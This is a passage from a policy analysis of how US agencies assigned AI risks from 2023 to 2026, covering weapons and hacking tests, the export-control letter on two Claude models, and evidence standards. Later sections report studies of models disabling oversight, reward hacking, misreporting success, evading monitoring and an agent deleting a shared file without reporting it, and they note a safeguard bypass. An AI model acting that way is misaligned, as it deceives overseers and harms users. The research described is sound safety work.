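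These tests were voluntary and unclassified. The memorandum added classified tests, but only for weapons and hacking. It assigned the cyber tests to the NSA and the nuclear tests to the NNSA, and required Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the institute to plan tests for chemical and biological threats. It added no classified tests for system autonomy. That may have been sensible, because the company that trained a misaligned model holds the useful secrets about it. But it left autonomy to the institute, the youngest and weakest body on the list, while hacking and biology each had at least two bodies.

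Old mandates also affected how officials framed the tests. The NSA was to measure how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations. That wording does not cover an agent that starts an attack without instruction, although many of the same tests would reveal its skill. The memorandum also required the institute to write guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on preventing misuse. The topics did not include autonomy, even though the institute was supposed to test for it.

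### Control as a problem for the military

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate centred on "demonstrable risks". In July the administration published its AI Action Plan. AGORA, a public archive of AI policies, reproduces the plan in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

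The plan gave more support to research on controlling AI than its deregulatory opening suggested. It acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how frontier systems work internally and often cannot explain a particular output. It recommended a programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation taking part. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake.

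An old agency, DARPA, did take up the problem of controlling AI as a research subject. It could do so because the plan presented the problem as an obstacle to using AI in the armed forces, and the Pentagon is used to dealing with unreliable equipment. DARPA funds research but cannot tell a company to change a model. For weapons and hacking, by contrast, the plan called on CAISI to evaluate frontier models together with agencies that had the relevant expertise. It also recommended replacing voluntary attestations on DNA screening with an enforceable requirement for institutions that receive federal research money.

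The plan took a similar approach to accidents. To prepare for failures of AI systems, it recommended revising CISA's existing playbooks for cyber incidents so that security officers would consult AI officials and CAISI. The office that handles cyber intrusions would thus be the first to handle an AI failure.

The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the AI systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. These are nearly the opposites of misalignment and loss of control, respectively.

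The definitions weaken any claim that officials neglected misalignment because nobody could put it into official language. The government could use them here because it was buying the systems. It already had contracts, acceptance tests and the power to end a supplier's contract, and the memorandum directs agencies to use that power against companies that repeatedly depart from its policies. The same passage requires that no supplier be able to switch off or alter a system the military depends on, so part of the concern was control over vendors. None of this applies to a model that a company trains for itself or sells only to the public.

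NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, including its instruction to test system autonomy. It did not replace that instruction with a civilian equivalent, and it was not addressed to the secretary of commerce, who oversees CAISI. CAISI may still test for autonomy where companies agree, but the memorandum that the Biden White House had described as the institute's formal charter is no longer in force.

### The cyber order of June 2026

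Three days before NSPM-11, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which is now the main federal policy on frontier models. According to its text in the Federal Register, the order relies on a classified benchmark that tests models' hacking ability, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop within 60 days. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was only to be consulted. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

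A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. Some early accounts wrongly said that the 30 days came before the public launch rather than before this limited release.

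The procedure is meant to give defenders a head start. Officials can use the new model to look for flaws in government networks, and a power company or bank can repair its software before criminals obtain similar tools. CISA must also help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The procedure doesn't let officials delay a release because the model tested badly.

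The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with voluntary help from industry. AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them, and several organisations may report the same one. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. The order also directs prosecutors to decades-old statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud.

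The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares covered models to dual-use goods such as lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms-related exports. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

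The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not be covered. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, Rosen and O'Brien collected objections on this point from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman wanted the definition to include CBRN capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research autonomously, so that the government would notice other dangers before they materialised. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the best model in one field is often near the top in others, but officials who receive a model because of its hacking ability will mostly examine that ability.

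Joe O'Brien raised the problem of models that a company never intends to release. Developers use their strongest systems internally first, sometimes to do AI research, and a procedure tied to release may never apply to them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month were in internal testing.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the government has answered these objections. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. The secret tests might measure how agents behave without instructions, although the order does not require this.

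DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models and had a key role in the testing programme, though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part. Such a role is self-reinforcing in the way Pierson described, because an agency that tests every model gains experience that no rival has and so becomes the obvious candidate for the next task.

The table sets out the main assignments from 2023 to 2026.

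| Risk | Agency | Older law or mandate | AI task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, through the NNSA | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Secret tests of models (2024) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Homeland Security and Energy | Homeland Security Act, 2002; Energy's national laboratories | Misuse study (2023); plan for secret tests (2024) |
| Hacking by capable models | NSA | Directive on sensitive government systems, 1990 | Secret tests (2024); threshold for covered models (2026) |
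| Attacks on civilian agencies | CISA | Federal information security law, 2014 | Directives and defensive tools (2026) |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Treasury | Responsibility for the financial sector's security | Clearinghouse (2026) |
| AI-aided computer crime | Justice Department | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | Priority for prosecution (2026) |
| Foreign training of models on US clouds | Commerce | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Proposed reporting rules (2023) |
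| Evasion of human control | AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | None specific to this risk | Voluntary tests of "system autonomy" (2024, instruction rescinded 2026) |
| Loss of control over the government's own AI | Defence and intelligence agencies | Procurement and information security law | Test methods and contract terms (2026) |

### Did the older agencies cause the choice?

Biden's 2023 order named weapons, hacking and evasion of control as serious dangers, but only weapons and hacking received a programme of work. A general reluctance to regulate cannot explain this difference, because the same officials named all three dangers on the same day. The evidence for the dangers also differed less than the work assigned to them. The four senators, who had reason to make their case look strong, admitted in 2024 that a dedicated person could find much of the relevant weapons information online,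 and their worst case was something that models might "one day" make possible. However, tests for misuse were easier to design, as MIRI acknowledged, and that could have led officials to put misuse first even without the influence of existing agencies.

Comparing nuclear and biological weapons tests the inheritance explanation without relying on misalignment. The 2023 order singled out biological weapons for "particular focus", but NSM-25 set a faster schedule for nuclear testing. It gave the Energy Department 180 days to complete its first nuclear evaluation, while the agencies sharing responsibility for biology and chemistry had 210 days just to write a roadmap. If concern alone had set the pace, secret biological tests should have come first. For nuclear risks, however, one department already had the legal authority, the laboratories and the secret information. Biology is also harder to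 test because so much depends on practical laboratory skill, but this probably does not explain the whole difference.

The legal side of the theory is weaker than the organisational side. Commerce used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on both biological weapons and self-replication, and could presumably have used it to demand tests for deception. Biden's officials could stretch an existing law to cover misalignment, at least for reporting, but they had no established agency with people who could judge the results.

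The 2026 order fits the theory less well. The NNSA and the other weapons agencies still existed, and the Energy Department had been testing models for nuclear risk since 2024 or earlier, yet Trump's order set a threshold only for hacking. A better explanation is that officials were responding to the one danger they had recently seen demonstrated. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, repeatedly connects the order to Mythos, which had appeared about two months earlier.

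Inheritance also failed to predict which agency would be chosen when several had a claim. CAISI had been leading the government's evaluations of models for national security risks, including hacking, and deBlanc-Knowles warned that a parallel process would confuse companies about whom to work with. The choice of the Treasury for the clearinghouse is even stranger, because CISA and NIST already processed reports of software flaws, and NIST ran the national database of them. Sara Ann Brackett, in the same Atlantic Council collection, called the choice "puzzling", and a legal commentary on Mondaq noted doubts because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's core competences. The Treasury has long been responsible for the security of banks, and in 2023 Biden had it report on AI-related cyber risks to them. But almost any department has a link of that kind, so it explains little.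 Disputes over the order's drafting, and a later contest between the agencies, are likelier explanations.

Inheritance better explains which arrangements lasted. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute by executive action, so the lack of an existing agency was not an absolute barrier. But executive action could not make the institute permanent, and a new administration changed its name and mandate within two years, while the NSA, an established agency, gained power under both presidents.

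Inherited agencies therefore probably shaped the division of work in 2023 and 2024, including the thin treatment of models that evade control. They mattered less in 2026. The NSA made it possible to act on hacking within about two months and without a new law, but Mythos probably made officials want to act. The orders record assignments but seldom the reasons for them. Drafts showing that officials had looked for an agency to handle evasion of control, and had found none willing to do it, would be much stronger evidence about the 2023 and 2024 decisions than the pattern of assignments is.

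## The export-control order on two Claude models in June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department's order lasted eighteen days, and it is the best available case for judging how far officials can extend an old law to cover an AI risk.

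### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend their own systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

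*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two incompatible accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, some much weaker, could write the same demonstration.

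Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

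On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the controls on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

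### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. BIS usually controls an item by putting it on a public list, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions, even if the item is not listed. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally involves. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts.

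BIS needs a recognised danger to justify a letter. The 2018 statute behind the regulations requires the president to control activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Hacking is not on that list. The nearest entry is military intelligence, since some of these services, such as Russia's GRU, are known for breaking into networks. This is probably why Lutnick cited the rule on military-intelligence end uses. He wrote that there was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

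The rule is a poor match for Lutnick's order. It applies to China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other named countries, but his letter applied to all foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* also defines the forbidden use as making, operating or maintaining military items in support of an intelligence service. Lutnick did not explain how Fable would contribute to that.

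He also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which Commerce had apparently never used. Four House members from both parties asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a July hearing, where he said that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one (S&P Global 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter.

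When asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, Kessler said that this was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. BIS, which could restrict a model, therefore left the assessment to CAISI, which had no power to restrict one.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter covered people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a visiting Indian engineer, the law treats this as an export to India, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home. US permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

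A deemed export requires a "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016), a company releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing. Someone who asks Fable to repair a program sees the repaired program but not the model's weights, design or source code, which stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore describes it as "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model.

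BIS itself had long taken a similar view of cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access that would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

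Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should matter for models if it doesn't matter for ordinary software.

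A better argument is that some individual answers are controlled technology. According to an earlier essay in Just Security, existing law already covers AI outputs, and Rozenshtein thinks the law arguably covers answers that help someone build cyberattack tools. This argument avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with tax forms and school essays.

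Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to undo.

### Sorting users by nationality

Officials wanted to limit what Fable could do for anyone, but they used a law that controls who may have it. If Fable could help someone break into a hospital's network, it could help an American criminal as easily as a Russian one. Under the letter, the American could keep using it, but a British engineer trying to protect the hospital could not. The letter also barred some of Anthropic's researchers, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

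A nationality test made some sense if the main fear was foreign espionage. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. But a control limited to the countries named in the rule would have addressed that fear better, and a competent spy could get around a nationality test by using an American's account.

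The legal category also affected Anthropic's response. The company changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply. That data would not stop a model from helping an attacker. Export law gave officials a way to put pressure on the company, but they lifted the order after Anthropic added a filter to the product, a fix that was unrelated to exports and applied to Americans and foreigners alike.

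Export law also did not settle how dangerous a model must be to be restricted. Hoefer contrasts two standards, and Commerce never said which it was using. Officials can restrict a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or because it has a sensitive ability at all. Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same work is a strong defence under the first standard but almost irrelevant under the second.

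### The case for inheritance, and the problem of elastic laws

The Commerce Department used its existing export-control power because neither the June order nor Congress had given it a power designed to block a release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no option except private, one-off directives. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary procedure.

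Some lawyers had anticipated this, which matters because the inheritance explanation has few predictions made in advance. In 2023 Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf argued in *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, published by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, that BIS could use its existing powers, including "is informed" letters, to keep AI models from foreign weapons programmes. A year later the Institute for Law & AI judged that export controls were likely to be used in new ways to oversee AI in the near future. Its survey deliberately included many doubtful powers, so some correct predictions were to be expected, but it ranked export controls near the top.

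The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a competing explanation. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The quarrel may well explain why officials treated Anthropic so harshly, but it doesn't explain the whole episode. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, apparently without receiving a letter.

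The greater difficulty for the inheritance explanation is that the poor legal fit mattered so little. In the four-slot analysis, a deceptive model failed the first slot because it had no measurable property to list. Lutnick's letter didn't need one because it named two products. Export officials also lacked a general power to order a model withdrawn or retrained, yet their licence requirement led to a worldwide withdrawal within hours and a newly trained filter within three weeks. If officials had been as alarmed by a model deceiving its developer, they could have tried a similar letter, so poor fit cannot by itself explain why they left misalignment out.

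Consumer protection law, like export law, can be stretched to cover AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the commission has obtained settlements requiring companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. The institute suggested that the commission might treat careless AI development as an unfair practice and seek safety measures and outside audits. The commission does not need a foreign buyer or a weapon to use this power, which could plausibly cover a misaligned product that was likely to harm consumers. But the institute saw little sign in 2024 that the commission wanted a broader role in AI safety, so the obstacle was less the law than the lack of an agency that regarded the problem as its own.

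Defenders of the legal side of the theory can reply that even the June letter depended on there being a foreign user. Weinstein and Wolf acknowledged that export controls cannot cover activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreign persons, so the controls would not apply to a model that deceives an all-American team during training. This reply is weak on jurisdiction, because AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers and the letter already covered those at Anthropic. Rozenshtein considers access to the weights, which only insiders have, the cleanest fit for export law.

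The reply is stronger as a point about the purpose of export law. Under the military-intelligence rule, officials must see an unacceptable risk that a foreign intelligence service will benefit, and a model deceiving its owner is not evidence of that risk. Barring foreign researchers would also be counterproductive, because the model would keep running and the developer would have fewer people to find out what was wrong with it. Export law is therefore a bad tool for misalignment, but officials used it for an unreliable safeguard even though it was a bad tool for that too.

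The Bureau of Industry and Security was more conventional when it wrote a standing rule. In November 2026, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule thus deals with remote use by controlling the shipment of a physical item. It also formally rescinds a Biden-era rule, never enforced, that would have controlled model weights. A letter that fits the law poorly can work for eighteen days if its recipient would rather negotiate than sue, but a general rule has to withstand lawsuits from a whole industry, so legal fit probably matters more for a rule.

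## The explanation from evidence standards

On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department renamed its AI testing body CAISI and gave it a new mandate. The centre was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it tested models for dangers to national security, according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

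Officials could have drawn up this list without any influence from old agencies or laws, by starting with the dangers that someone could demonstrate to them. By 2025 testers could watch a model break into a practice network or answer a virologist's questions. The evidence that models scheme against their developers came from staged experiments that even sympathetic scientists distrusted. On this view, governments would have ranked misalignment second whatever agencies they had, because they had too little evidence to rank it first.

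"Demonstrable", though, can mean either that someone has already demonstrated a risk or that a good test exists that could demonstrate it. The difference matters for biology, where researchers could run a proper experiment well before any experiment gave a clearly positive result.

### Why misuse was easier to test

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability (its ability to perform an act) from its propensity (its tendency to attempt the act). A test for misuse mostly has to establish capability, because a criminal supplies the intention. The tester can tell the model to break into a network and see whether it succeeds. A test for misalignment has to establish whether the model would attempt the act without being told to, so the tester can't simply give the instruction.

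The two kinds of claim also need very different numbers of test runs. If a model breaks into a network in twelve out of twelve independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate on that network is at least 78%. If another tester watches twelve runs for signs of deception and sees none, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at the same confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs with no sign of deception, and at that rate a model that answers millions of requests a day could still deceive thousands of people daily.

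The clean runs must also resemble ordinary use, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could otherwise pass all 3,000. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models were very good at telling test transcripts from real conversations.

### How much proof a rule needs

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take early on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave them no time to prepare.

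Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and nineteen co-authors took up the problem later that year in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in Science. They wanted policy to be guided by evidence and also to help produce it faster, for example through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. A 2024 forerunner of the article sounded stricter. It said that if policymakers chose "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

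Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized that earlier version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. And a long run of success can hide a coming failure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986.

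Casper and colleagues' main argument depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents would supply the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one, an AI institute, by February 2025 and had proposed parts of two others.

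If a government is sincere when it says it lacks the evidence to regulate misalignment, it should at least be collecting some. Biden's 2023 order took a small step by making developers report any tests for self-replication. Trump revoked it, and his June 2026 order gathers information only on hacking.

People have also demanded proof when opposing misuse rules, which is awkward for this explanation. In August 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Officials who applied that standard evenly in 2024 would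 have rejected rules on AI and weapons too. Casper and colleagues also compare such demands to the tobacco industry's old tactics, which implies that companies can lobby for evidence standards.

### Biology, on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers measure the risk of misuse as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. The first attempts involved no laboratory work. In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* by Soice and colleagues described a class exercise at MIT. Within an hour, chatbots had given students without scientific training the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell what the students would have found with a search engine.

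Two better-designed studies appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared attack plans that teams had written with and without a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about biological threats. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on average, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

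*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. This one had 153 participants, nearly all beginners. About half could use the leading models of three companies, with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

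Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

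So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. AI users did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones.

The effect was much larger when people only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Their average score on one virology test rose from 0.05 to 0.28, although on a longer written exercise the people without models did about as well. An official could read all this evidence as proof of a growing danger or of a small one, depending on whether the hard part of making a biological weapon is knowing what to do or doing it by hand.

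### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger, partly because no novice has to carry out the model's advice. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had beaten a far harder network, called Zero Energy.

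Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months building this network with a security company and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

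The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The result therefore shows the models' skill, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. Still, this kind of result makes a threshold easy to write, because one generation of models never succeeded on the test and the next always did.

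### Scheming, cheating and other misalignment

Summerfield and colleagues, all then at AISI, examined the research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and wrote down the most impressive signs. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it.

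Studies of scheming had some of the same faults, such as relying on striking anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, but it is hard to tell whether they were scheming or just obeying a forceful instruction.

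Summerfield and colleagues concluded that the methods were too weak "to allow strong claims either way". An official who read this in July 2025 had a reason to put off strict rules on scheming, though the conclusion was not evidence that the danger was small.

Researchers have since begun to count how often models misbehave without any prompting. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, classifies this as loss of control. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and did not report it. The margins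 of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 4.1%, but the plausible range was 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other groups have found similar behaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. No tester had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor misses some cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

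These studies measure petty misconduct, and nobody knows how well a low cheating rate predicts what a model will do when the stakes are much higher. But the biology trial has a similar weakness, since growing cells in a dish is very different from starting an epidemic. By late 2026, researchers could measure at least the milder forms of misalignment, so officials could no longer leave it out on the grounds that it was unmeasurable.

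### Did federal decisions follow the evidence?

| Date | Evidence | Federal decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MIT class exercise, with no comparison group | |
| October 2023 | | Biden's order names weapons, hacking and evasion of control, and assigns work on the first two |
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI find no significant uplift in biology | |
| October 2024 | | NSM-25 orders classified tests for hacking and nuclear weapons, and a plan for chemical and biological ones |
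| June 2025 | | CAISI's mandate lists biosecurity among "demonstrable" risks |
| February 2026 | Laboratory trial finds no clear effect on completion | |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes AISI's simulated network attack | |
| June 2026 | | Trump's order sets a threshold for hacking only |

Biden's order doesn't fit the idea that officials waited for proof. It set up a large programme of work on weapons when the public evidence on biology was little more than a class exercise and some warnings from AI companies. The controlled studies came out three months later and found little uplift, but officials continued the work. When the Commerce Department called biosecurity a demonstrable risk in 2025, researchers had good ways of testing for uplift but no strong public result.

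A defender could reply that the 2023 order mostly commissioned studies, and that a careful government investigates a plausible danger before anyone has proved it. Casper and colleagues would agree. But this argument applies even more strongly to models that evade human control, the least understood danger in the order, and Biden commissioned no study of it. A lack of methods only partly explains this omission. Early in 2023, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and OpenAI published the results that March. Officials could at least have asked for more such tests.

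The explanation fits the events of 2026 much better. Trump's order set a threshold for hacking, where a model had just shown a sharp rise in skill, but none for biology, where the largest public trial had found no clear effect four months earlier. Nothing public shows that White House officials had read the trial, but a strict evidence standard would have led to the same order.

One item in CAISI's mandate is hard to explain by evidence alone. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. It is about as hard to detect as a hidden aim, since both stay invisible until the right moment. Yet the mandate includes covert behaviour when a foreign adversary might be responsible and omits it for American models.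 Better evidence can hardly explain this difference, but it fits security agencies' habit of looking for foreign culprits.

### Whether familiar harms need less proof

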